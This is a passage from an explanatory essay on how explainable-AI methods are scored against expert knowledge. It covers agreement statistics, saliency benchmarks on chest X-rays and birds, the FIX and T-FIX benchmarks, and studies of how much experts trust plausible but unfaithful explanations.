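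*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) instead asked five professionals with experience in bank auditing and compliance to rate, from 1 to 5, the quality of SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions. They said the explanations gave them the wording they needed to justify audit findings. But the model had only four features: the amount, the frequency of transactions, a change of location and the time of day. Each is a familiar sign of fraud, so an explanation that ranked them in the wrong order could still have looked sensible.

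A list made in advance can't be influenced by the explanation, but it may be incomplete. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a system that speeds up AI agents, which repeatedly ask a large language model to choose from a fixed set of options, such as which software tools to use next. The system instead makes these choices with a small classifier that works from a table. Language models design the columns by studying logs of the agent's successful runs. One column might record how many steps the agent has taken, and another whether a tool has often appeared with others.

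Levy and colleagues showed experts 15 to 25 of these features for each of five applications and asked them to rank the features and rate their usefulness from 1 to 5. The experts also flagged features they would not have listed beforehand, which the researchers describe as previously overlooked. Scoring the system against a list made in advance would have counted these features as mistakes.

Reactions have the opposite weakness, because people can find a reason for almost any feature once they have seen it. The experts rated 86% of TabAgent's features 4 or higher. The features may well have been good, since other language models had already filtered out the ones they considered irrelevant, but generous experts would have produced a similar figure. Adding a few features known to be useless would help distinguish good features from generous ratings. Researchers could also ask experts for a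 list first, then show them the explanation and record which answers change.

### Separate answers or a joint one

The factory group had to agree on a single list. Discussion lets people correct one another, and a production expert and a data analyst are likely to know different things about a column. But the final list doesn't show where people disagreed. If half the group thought a column was highly important and the other half thought it hardly mattered, they might settle on "medium", and the column would look the same as one that everybody considered medium. Alfeo and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much they disagreed at the start.

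Separate answers make it possible to measure agreement. For rankings, a common measure is Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking. To calculate it, we add up the ranks that each feature receives, measure how much these totals vary, and divide by the largest variation possible. Suppose three loan officers rank three features:

| Feature | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Total |
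|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The average total is 6, and the squared differences from it add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. If all three officers had agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and the squared differences would have added up to 18. W is therefore 14/18, or 0.78.

For TabAgent's features, W was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.83. This is strong agreement, but even random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of experts, which is 0.33 for three experts and 0.1 for ten.

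Levy and colleagues also measured how much experts agreed on whether features were useful. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula for top-k precision, and found a value of 0.81 (interval 0.74 to 0.87). The correction matters when most answers are positive. If each expert independently called 86% of the features useful, any two would agree on about 76% of the features by chance, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean that they actually agreed on about 95%. The study covered only five applications and a small number of logs, so experts may agree less about other features.

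Separate answers also let researchers estimate how high a score an explainer could reasonably reach. They can score each expert's list against the other experts' lists, using the same rule they use for the explainer. If the factory experts had matched one another on 60% of the columns, an explainer that scored 60% would have agreed with them as well as they agreed among themselves, but that score would have been poor if the experts had matched on 95%.

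## What do experts supply when single measurements mean nothing to them?

Experts can rate the columns of a table because each column has a name and a meaning, but a single pixel of an X-ray has neither. To show where a lung has collapsed, a radiologist has to mark a region. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025), in *The FIX Benchmark*, point out that attributions are only as interpretable as the features they describe. Surgeons think in terms of organs and cosmologists in terms of large structures of matter, but models in both fields receive thousands of pixels.

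Experts supply something larger than a single measurement, such as a region, a description or a rule. Researchers then convert it into a form that a program can compare with an explanation. The conversion involves choices that the experts didn't make, and some of these affect the scores as much as the experts' knowledge does.

### Outlines on chest X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared radiologists' drawings with saliency maps, which show an image's attributions as a heat map. They trained convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around a lung, an enlarged heart or a medical device. The training labels recorded which findings were present but not where they were.

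Two radiologists outlined the findings in the test images, and their outlines served as the true features. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings. Scoring their outlines against the first set gave a human benchmark, which the paper factory study lacked.

The researchers used two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. Hit rate is the share of cases in which the highest-rated pixel, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, lies inside the true outline. The measures can disagree, as when one heat map for fluid around a lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

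A heat map has no edge, so the researchers needed a cutoff to turn it into an outline. They used a standard method that separates bright pixels from dark ones, and a cutoff tuned for IoU led to similar findings.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven explainers they tested. It identifies the areas of the network's last convolutional layer that raised the score for a finding, then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The next table compares it with the human benchmark, using figures from the researchers' July 2022 manuscript.

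| Grad-CAM compared with the second group of radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall (lung lesions) | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, because an enlarged blob can't trace a small lesion or a thin tube. The network detected medical devices very well (AUC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues scored only images in which the network had detected the finding, and they acknowledge that a poor map could still come from either the network or the explainer.

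For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than that of the second group of radiologists. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the second group's IoU was at most 0.64. The radiologists evidently disagreed about where consolidation ends, so the "true" outline depended partly on who drew it.

The radiologists supply the location of each finding. The researchers then assume that the pixels in that location are the ones that should matter, which isn't true of every finding. Radiologists usually recognize an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so the edges of the chest matter to the diagnosis even though they lie outside an outline of the heart.

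Most of the networks and explainers that Saporta and colleagues tested date from the 2010s, but Grad-CAM remains in use, and later studies have involved doctors in several ways:

- **Outlines:** *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 images. The average IoU was 0.72 and the hit rate 0.91. This doesn't show that heat maps have improved, because a CT image shows a thin slice of the body, while an X-ray superimposes everything in the chest. The few lesions that Grad-CAM missed were typically very small or faint.
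- **Inspection:** *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* measured how much of the heat map for pneumonia fell inside the lungs. Existing neural networks outlined the lungs, and a physician only inspected the results. This is a lenient test, since a heat map on the wrong lung would pass.
- **Ratings:** For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for correct predictions and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. They found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. These are reactions to the output, not comparisons with outlines drawn in advance.

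### A field guide to birds

Experts may already have written down which features matter. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) used AllAboutBirds, an online guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, to find the features that distinguish five species of waxwings and sparrows. They took two to four features for each species and outlined them wherever they were visible in 300 photographs, 60 per species.

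The ornithologists decided which features identify a species, and the researchers chose which of those to include and where each one begins and ends in a photograph. Some of the guide's knowledge can't be outlined this way. Cedar waxwings, for example, lack the white wing markings of Bohemian waxwings, and a missing marking has no pixels to outline. The guide also describes what helps people tell birds apart, and a network may do equally well using other features.

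Kondapaneni and colleagues wanted to test explainers that produce several heat maps for one image. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) makes one map per neuron, or about 8,000 for the network they describe. Their own method, DCNE, condenses the CRP maps with the most attribution into ten. The score for each outlined feature is the IoU of the map that matches it best.

This rule penalizes explainers that produce a single map. If a bird has three features of equal size and the map highlights exactly those three, the map's IoU with each feature is only 1/3, because two-thirds of the highlighted area belongs to the other two. An explainer that highlighted the same pixels in three separate maps, one per feature, could score 1.

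Under this rule, an explainer with more maps also has more chances to match by luck. Kondapaneni and colleagues report that DCNE needed only 1/30 as many maps as CRP and scored slightly lower. Some of CRP's small advantage could come from these extra chances, so a fairer comparison would include the same number of random maps. The researchers also tuned each explainer's cutoff to the outlines, using a separate set of images.

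### From a statement about voids to a formula

Outlining regions by hand is slow, so Jin and colleagues also tried to turn experts' knowledge into formulas that can score any image or text. Their FIX benchmark covers six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. It scores ways of dividing an input into groups of features, such as regions of an image or phrases in a text. The score, FIXScore, takes three steps:

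1. A function called ExpertAlign gives each proposed group a score between 0 and 1.
2. Each pixel, word or time step receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does.
3. FIXScore is the average over all pixels, words or time steps.

If the only group covers half of an image and has an ExpertAlign score of 0.8, the FIXScore is 0.4. Groups that cover more of the image can therefore raise the score.

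Only ExpertAlign uses expert knowledge. For photographs of gallbladder surgery, surgeons had outlined the organs, so a group's ExpertAlign is its highest IoU with any outlined region. The rule is the same for chest X-rays, with 14 anatomical structures, but Jin and colleagues used a neural network to outline them because they found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. Here the expert knowledge is radiologists' practice of describing X-rays in terms of anatomy.

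The other four datasets have no outlines. One contains mass maps, which show how matter is distributed across part of the sky. A model has to use each map to predict Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly matter is spread. Cosmologists know that voids (large regions with less matter than average) and clusters (dense spots) are informative. They can interpret a group of pixels more easily if it is all void or all cluster than if it mixes the two.

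To convert this into a function, Jin and colleagues followed earlier studies and counted a pixel as void if its value is below 0, and as cluster if its value is more than three standard deviations above 0. Let P_v and P_c be the shares of a group's pixels that are void and cluster, and let v and c be the same shares after removing all other pixels, so that v + c = 1. Then

ExpertAlign = (P_v + P_c) × (1 − H/2), where H = −v log₂ v − c log₂ c

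The first factor is the share of the group that a cosmologist could name. The second is the group's purity, which is 1 when the group contains only one kind of structure.

| Void pixels | Cluster pixels | Other pixels | First factor | Purity | ExpertAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Jin and colleagues write that purity is 0 for an even mixture, but their formula gives 0.5, so the penalty for mixing is weaker than they describe.

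A more serious problem is that the formula ignores size. Cosmologists call a region a void because it is a large connected area, but the function accepts any pixel below 0. Scattered dark pixels would make a perfect group, and so would any single dark pixel. On this dataset, the formula therefore rewards single-pixel explanations, which the benchmark was meant to move away from. If every pixel is its own group, each void or cluster pixel scores 1 and the rest score 0, which gives the highest FIXScore that non-overlapping groups can reach.

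### How the grouping methods scored

The next table gives the main FIXScores. Jin and colleagues applied two methods to every dataset. Clustering merges similar segments, and Archipelago is an explainer that detects interactions between features. The specialized methods each suit one type of data. For example, Segment Anything, Quickshift and Watershed divide images into regions.

| Dataset | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best specialized method | Clustering | Archipelago |
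|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (Segment Anything) | 0.284 | 0.327 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) | 0.263 | 0.215 |
| Mass maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) | 0.552 | 0.554 |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.056 (slices of time) | 0.262 | 0.257 |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) | 0.668 | 0.677 |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) | 0.091 | 0.053 |

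Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge, but the table also shows weaknesses in the scoring. On the surgery images, no method scored higher than a single group containing the entire image, which gives a surgeon no useful information. That group's IoU with the largest outlined region equals the share of the image that the region covers, which averages 46%.

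On the mass maps, nearly every method, including random groups, scored about 0.55. The score for the whole map can't exceed the share of pixels that count as void or cluster, so at least 55% of pixels must be one or the other. Most of these are voids, since few pixels are far enough above 0 to be clusters. Almost any group will therefore be mostly void.

The politeness function starts from lists of words that earlier research had linked to politeness or rudeness, in categories such as gratitude and apology. Jin and colleagues used a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, and averaged these over each category. ExpertAlign is the average similarity between a group's words and whichever category suits the group best. If we split the group, each word can be compared with the category that suits it best, so the score can't fall. The formula therefore guarantees that phrases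 score at least as well as sentences, and single words at least as well as phrases. The scores were 0.611 for sentences, 0.635 for phrases and 0.685 for words. Jin and colleagues report that individual words appear to be the most expert-aligned features, but the formula would put words first or tied for first whatever psychologists believed.

Most of the specialized methods divide the input without using any model's prediction. Their FIXScores measure whether the groups would make sense to an expert, not whether the groups affected a model's prediction. An explainer would still have to assign credit to the groups, and someone would have to check that credit separately.

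### Criteria for explanations in words

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which can mention "large voids" directly. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that adapts the FIX approach to such explanations. Its seven tasks are the two from cosmology, the two from psychology, gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest, and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

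The expert knowledge for each task is a list of written criteria. For mass maps, one of the six criteria is that large, frequent voids indicate a lower Ωₘ. This criterion includes the word missing from the FIX formula and also states what voids imply. For sepsis, one criterion is that being over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely.

A language model, OpenAI's o3, wrote the first draft of each list from the scientific literature. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria, leaving about 90% unchanged. This could mean that the drafts were good or that the experts were generous, as with the ratings of TabAgent's features. Havaldar and colleagues describe expert review as optional for anyone adding a new field. Without it, the criteria would be a language model's summary of the scientific literature.

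Another language model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the judge:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merges claims that repeat each other.
2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and rates how well they match the criterion together: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
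4. Each claim receives the best score of any group it belongs to, and rejected or unrelated claims receive 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

The experts' feedback shaped the third step. An early version rated each claim separately, but doctors often need several facts at once. For instance, patients meet the SIRS criteria, a set of warning signs for sepsis, only if they have at least two of the signs. The experts also helped replace a scale with steps of 0.1, because nobody could say how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6.

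Suppose an explanation makes four claims about a patient: a temperature of 102°F, a fast heart rate, "advanced age" and visible distress. The temperature and heart rate together meet the SIRS criteria, so each gets 1. "Advanced age" gets 0.5 because it's unclear whether that means over 65. The data contain nothing about distress, so that claim gets 0. The score is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

An explanation that mentioned only the temperature and heart rate would score 1. Like precision, the measure penalizes claims that don't fit the criteria but not leaving out important evidence, so a model could improve its score by making fewer claims.

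### How the researchers checked the judge

Havaldar and colleagues checked the judge's work on 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators for each. The annotators were PhD students in machine learning who had co-written the paper and been trained by the experts. They rated the judge's output as correct, partly correct or wrong. By these ratings, its accuracy was 94% for extracting claims, 87% for filtering and grouping them, and 92% for the final ratings. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for extracting claims but only about 0.40 for the other two steps. The annotators also saw the judge's answer before giving their own.

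The experts examined 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the judge, especially about explicit evidence such as the word "please". They found more errors where a claim required interpretation. The judge gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova, but the experts considered this only partial evidence because many short-lived events fade that way. For surgery images, they noticed descriptions of tissue that wasn't there. They also objected that some sepsis explanations treated risk factors as diagnostic criteria.

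The scores depend on which model is the judge. Havaldar and colleagues repeated three tasks with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and concluded that the rankings were largely consistent. But for gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of six models with GPT-5-mini as the judge, second with Gemini and first with Qwen. GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations of mass maps scored 0.90 with GPT-5-mini and 0.65 with Qwen.

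### What the language models scored

The next table shows the scores GPT-5-mini gave six leading models of January 2026 when the researchers asked for an answer and a short explanation.

| Model | Mass maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder surgery | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.901 | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.522 | 0.410 |
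| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.827 | 0.916 | 0.753 | 0.675 | 0.376 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.677 | 0.529 | 0.355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.801 | 0.715 | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.697 | 0.315 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.836 | 0.668 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.685 | 0.337 | 0.562 |

No model was best at everything, and asking for more elaborate reasoning didn't consistently help. Havaldar and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, which combines many signs. The form of the criteria may also contribute, because a true statement about one abnormal vital sign usually earns only partial credit, and the doctors said real diagnosis is more flexible than fixed scoring rules.

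The high scores on mass maps are easier to explain, because some of the experts' knowledge was already in the input. The researchers colored the maps using the experts' thresholds for structures such as voids and clusters, and told the models what the colors meant.

An explanation could match the criteria even when the answer was wrong. On the supernova task, which has 14 classes, GPT-5-mini scored 0.891 for its explanations but classified 19% of the objects correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.630 with an accuracy of 4%, below the 7% expected from guessing. Across the tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and agreement with the criteria. The judge checks whether the evidence is in the input and whether experts would consider it relevant, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer.

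## What does agreement with experts show?

Language models can satisfy experts' criteria while giving wrong answers, as they did on the supernova task, so a high agreement score doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. The score depends both on whether the model relies on the features the experts named and on whether the explainer describes the model correctly.

### Four combinations of model and explainer

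Suppose the loan officer can choose only from the columns in the loan table and names income and debt. Two models predict every repayment score perfectly. One computes 2 × income − debt and the other computes 2 × tax − debt. One explainer accurately names the columns each model uses. A second has a bug that swaps the labels of income and tax. A third never runs the model and always prints the officer's list.

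| | Accurate explainer | Faulty explainer | Program that prints the officer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses income and debt | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Model uses tax and debt | Mismatch | Match | Match |

With the accurate explainer, a match shows that the model relies on the officer's features. The faulty explainer reverses the results, so the officer sees a sensible explanation of a model that doesn't use income at all. Other faults would produce other patterns. If we don't know whether an explainer is accurate, a match rules out only the case where the explainer is accurate and the model doesn't rely on the officer's features, and a mismatch rules out only the case where the explainer is accurate and the model does rely on them. This is the same blame problem as before, with the experts' list in place of the labeling formula.

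A program that prints the experts' list of features gets a perfect score on any measure of agreement with them. It would get the same score if the model being explained used only shoe size, so its score is no evidence about the model.

Most explainers fall somewhere between this program and an accurate one. Suppose an explainer describes the model correctly with probability d, and otherwise names the experts' features with probability q, whatever the model uses. The chance of a match is then

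d + (1 − d)q if the model relies on the experts' features

(1 − d)q if it doesn't

With d = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the probability of a match is 90% if the model relies on the experts' features and 10% if it doesn't, so a match multiplies the odds that it relies on them by nine. With d = 0.2 and the same q, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and a match multiplies the odds by only 1.5. For the program that prints the experts' list, both probabilities are 100%, so a match doesn't change the odds.

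*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that scoring explanations against experts' prior knowledge gives no useful information about how the model works, because that knowledge is independent of the model. This conclusion is correct when d is 0 but too strong otherwise, because an accurate explainer makes the score depend on the model.

Some real explainers may resemble the printing program. The text generators described in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* learn from human justifications, which raises q without raising d. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which explainers tended to highlight conspicuous parts of images, whether or not those parts carried information about the label. Experts often outline conspicuous objects too, so this tendency could produce matches that have little to do with the model.

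### The case against plausibility as a goal

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that agreement is a poor goal even for explainers that already describe the model well. It also cites a review of new explainers in which plausibility was the most common criterion among papers with a quantitative evaluation, measured in 68 of 181.

The paper mainly argues that a model should match the world and an explainer should match the model. Developers who keep the explainer fixed and retrain the model until its explanations look right may get a better model, but the explainer hasn't changed. If they instead keep the model fixed and choose the explainer that experts find most plausible, the model makes the same mistakes with more convincing explanations.

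The researchers call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction it explains is wrong. They tested 16 explainers on networks that grade brain tumors from MRI scans, and measured plausibility as the share of important features inside the outlined tumor. Explainers with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This was almost bound to happen, because all the explainers were applied to the same predictions, and one that puts more attribution on tumors in general will usually do so when the prediction is wrong. It will also give more plausible explanations of correct predictions.

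A doctor needs to know whether explanations look worse when the model is wrong, and the evidence on this is mixed. The same researchers earlier found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical imaging tasks. In another study, they found low to moderate correlations (around 0.3 to 0.4) between an explanation's plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct tumor grade.

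They also prove that a team of a person and a model can't outperform both of its members if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. The doctor accepts the model's answer if the explanation looks plausible, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If they accept 70% of answers, right or wrong, the team's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%

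which is worse than the model alone. If explanations of wrong answers look worse, so that the doctor accepts 90% of correct answers but only 20% of wrong ones, the accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 0.8 = 94.6%

To improve on the model in this example, the doctor has to reject wrong answers at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they reject correct ones. The calculation assumes that the doctor is equally accurate on the cases the model gets right and wrong, and that they either accept the model's answer or ignore it. The paper acknowledges that real doctors may combine their own opinion with the model's in other ways.

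The argument depends on people accepting predictions more often when the explanations are plausible. To test this, the researchers reanalyzed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumors on 25 scans, first alone and then with the model's answer and a heat map. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't. This fits the hypothesis, but agreement could also have raised the ratings, since a surgeon who had already reached the model's answer had a reason to rate its map highly. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was to grade, but not for the surgeon's first opinion.

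### Experts can be wrong in both directions

Haufe and colleagues consider human judgment important but insufficient on its own for testing an explanation. Experts may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern they don't know about, or accept an incorrect one because it gives them a false sense of understanding. People who trust a wrong explanation may change their beliefs to fit it.

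Suppressor variables can cause either mistake. A doctor may dismiss a correct explanation of the blood pressure model because it includes age, or may wrongly infer from the explanation that age is linked to the disease.

Sometimes a whole profession is wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* recounts that doctors long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Until then, an explanation that fit this belief would have looked sound to most experts.

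Photographs of the retina contain a signal that experts had missed. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs better than chance, according to research cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, but neural networks can. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. The model was right on about 86.5% of other photographs from the same source and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital, so the signal was not limited to one collection.

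The clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas, so they could not have written a useful list of true features in advance. The model's accuracy at the hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests the model uses the fovea. If so, a heat map that correctly highlighted the fovea would not have matched any difference the clinicians knew of.

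An unexpected feature can also be an artifact. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Based on earlier research, the company's researchers expected methylation, a chemical change to DNA, to matter most, but the model relied mainly on fragment length.

They then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths. On 25 people from a separate group, it had an AUC of 0.78 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a classifier based on methylation. The intervals are wide and overlap, and Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The explanation would score poorly against an expert list of methylation features whether or not fragment length reflects the disease, and only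 more data can show which is the case.

### What experts do when told an explanation is unfaithful

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people take faithfulness into account when an explanation agrees or disagrees with what they know. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

- **Male or female monarch butterflies:** the researchers taught the difference to the students but not to the doctors.
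- **Monarch or viceroy butterflies:** they taught the difference to both groups.
- **Pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays:** they taught neither group, because the doctors already knew the difference.

In each task, participants classified four images and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction for each. Each explanation included a heat map, which the researchers had drawn by hand over either the relevant region or an irrelevant one. It also included an "F-score" for faithfulness, unrelated to the accuracy measure of the same name, which is the share of altered inputs for which the explanation's simple model gives about the same output as the real model. The score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and participants had learned what it meant.

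The participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that every image came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate. The next table shows how much each change to the explanation raised average trust in two of the tasks. Asterisks mark the differences that the researchers considered statistically significant.

| Change to the explanation | Butterfly sexes: untaught doctors | Butterfly sexes: taught students | X-rays: students | X-rays: doctors |
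|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high F-score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low F-score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High F-score instead of low, relevant region | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High F-score instead of low, irrelevant region | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A low F-score means the heat map doesn't describe the model, so the map's location should have had little effect on trust. But doctors looking at X-rays still trusted the model 1.11 points more when an unfaithful map covered the relevant region. They would probably also have trusted the program that prints the expert's list. The effect isn't limited to doctors, since students reacted in much the same way after a short lesson on butterflies. In the task where both groups had the lesson, maps that covered a relevant region raised trust by 0.95 to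 1.63 points, and the F-score made almost no difference.

The evidence is weak for Han and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Only one of the four tests on laypeople was significant, and the students showed no clear response to either property of the X-ray explanations. The evidence for experts is much stronger, because the heat map's location had a significant effect in all eight tests. But doctors may not have ignored faithfulness completely. When the map was in the right place, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 points, with a p-value of 0.0026, just above the cutoff of about 0.0014 needed to correct for 36 tests. The participants had also only just learned about the F-score, and experts with more practice might give it more weight.

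### Stating the hypothesis first

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, give the example of a clinician who sees a heat map highlight fat in the liver and concludes, without checking, that the model has learned to recognize fatty liver. Their procedure replaces this impression with a test:

1. Write the hypothesis as "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it covers and B defines the explanation it predicts. For example, if a road picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing.
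2. Compute the explanations for many cases, and find the share of the cases covered by A in which B holds. This share is the hypothesis's validity.
3. Choose one case that fits the hypothesis, and measure how far the other explanations are from its explanation. A small median distance means that the explanations are consistent.
4. Use these distances to predict which cases fit the hypothesis, and measure the accuracy of the predictions with AUC.

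The third step is useful because validity depends on a sharp cutoff. An explanation that assigns 81% of the attribution to the crossing counts as a success, and so does one that assigns 99%, although the second fits the hypothesis better.

Cinà and colleagues first tried the procedure on an invented table, in which the label depends on x₂ + x₁ when x₃ is 1 and on x₂ − x₁ when x₃ is 0. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and predicted that SHAP would give x₁ a positive value whenever x₁ was negative and x₃ was 0. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20 because the explanations differed in how much credit they gave x₂. The prediction didn't concern x₂, so they removed it from the distance. The median then fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92, which they considered a reasonable match.

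The researchers changed the distance after seeing the first result, so they had not fixed the whole test in advance. In the first version of the paper, even the hypothesis came from one explanation, and they then checked it against the others. Checking the others still prevents a researcher from generalizing from a single striking example. A stricter test would fix both the hypothesis and the distance before trying them on new rows.

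A high AUC also doesn't confirm a hypothesis. In another experiment, a network classified a red shape as big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture. One hypothesis was that the red shape gets at least 10% of the attribution, and another was that it gets less than 5% when the prediction is correct. Both had high AUCs, because the AUC measures how well the distances separate cases that fit a hypothesis from cases that don't. It doesn't measure how common each kind of case is, which validity measures directly.

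A better test of the procedure used two language models that answer questions about short texts. The researchers had trained one of them only on texts with the answer in the first sentence, so they knew it was biased toward that sentence. In many cases the biased model's explanations gave the first sentence about half of the attribution, while the other model's usually gave it about 10%. The procedure could therefore distinguish the biased model from the other.

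Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that all of this assumes reasonably faithful explanations. Stating a hypothesis in advance stops experts from reinterpreting the output, but the output of the program that prints the officer's list would still match any hypothesis the officer based on that list.

### When agreement is worth measuring

If a separate test has shown that an explainer describes a model accurately, agreement with experts can show whether the model relies on features the experts recognize, but not whether those features are the right ones. The separate test can't use the experts' list of features, and it should involve the same model or a very similar one.

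Agreement can also help in choosing between equally faithful explanations. Under the lender's rule of "high income or low debt", for example, an explainer that looks for sufficient features could correctly name either of applicant C's advantages. Choosing the advantage that the loan officer finds more natural does not make the explanation less accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among their criteria for a good explanation because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Greater acceptance is a benefit only when the prediction is correct, so researchers should report plausibility separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

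**Finding bad models.** Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, deny that an expert's outline is the true explanation of a prediction, but they point out that a mismatch between an explanation and the outline may reveal bad behavior by the model. They want developers to use explanations to question models more than to justify them. This only works if the explainer detects the bad feature, and many don't. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a test on X-rays of enlarged hearts in which only two of six explainers responded strongly to a known spurious signal.

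The experts also need a reason to believe that the feature is irrelevant. A radiologist has such a reason when a heat map highlights a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, because the stamp is not part of the patient. But when a heat map highlights the fovea for a model that predicts sex, an ophthalmologist knows only that the result is unfamiliar, which is a reason to investigate the model rather than reject it.

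*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) shows one way to study whether experts notice such problems. Six clinicians compared SHAP plots from two models that predict the survival of prostate cancer patients. The models performed similarly but behaved differently. For each patient, the clinicians saw each model's five most important features and chose the plot that seemed to show the better prediction. Both plots came from SHAP, so the study compared models rather than explainers. Six clinicians are too few to establish how reliably doctors can make this choice.

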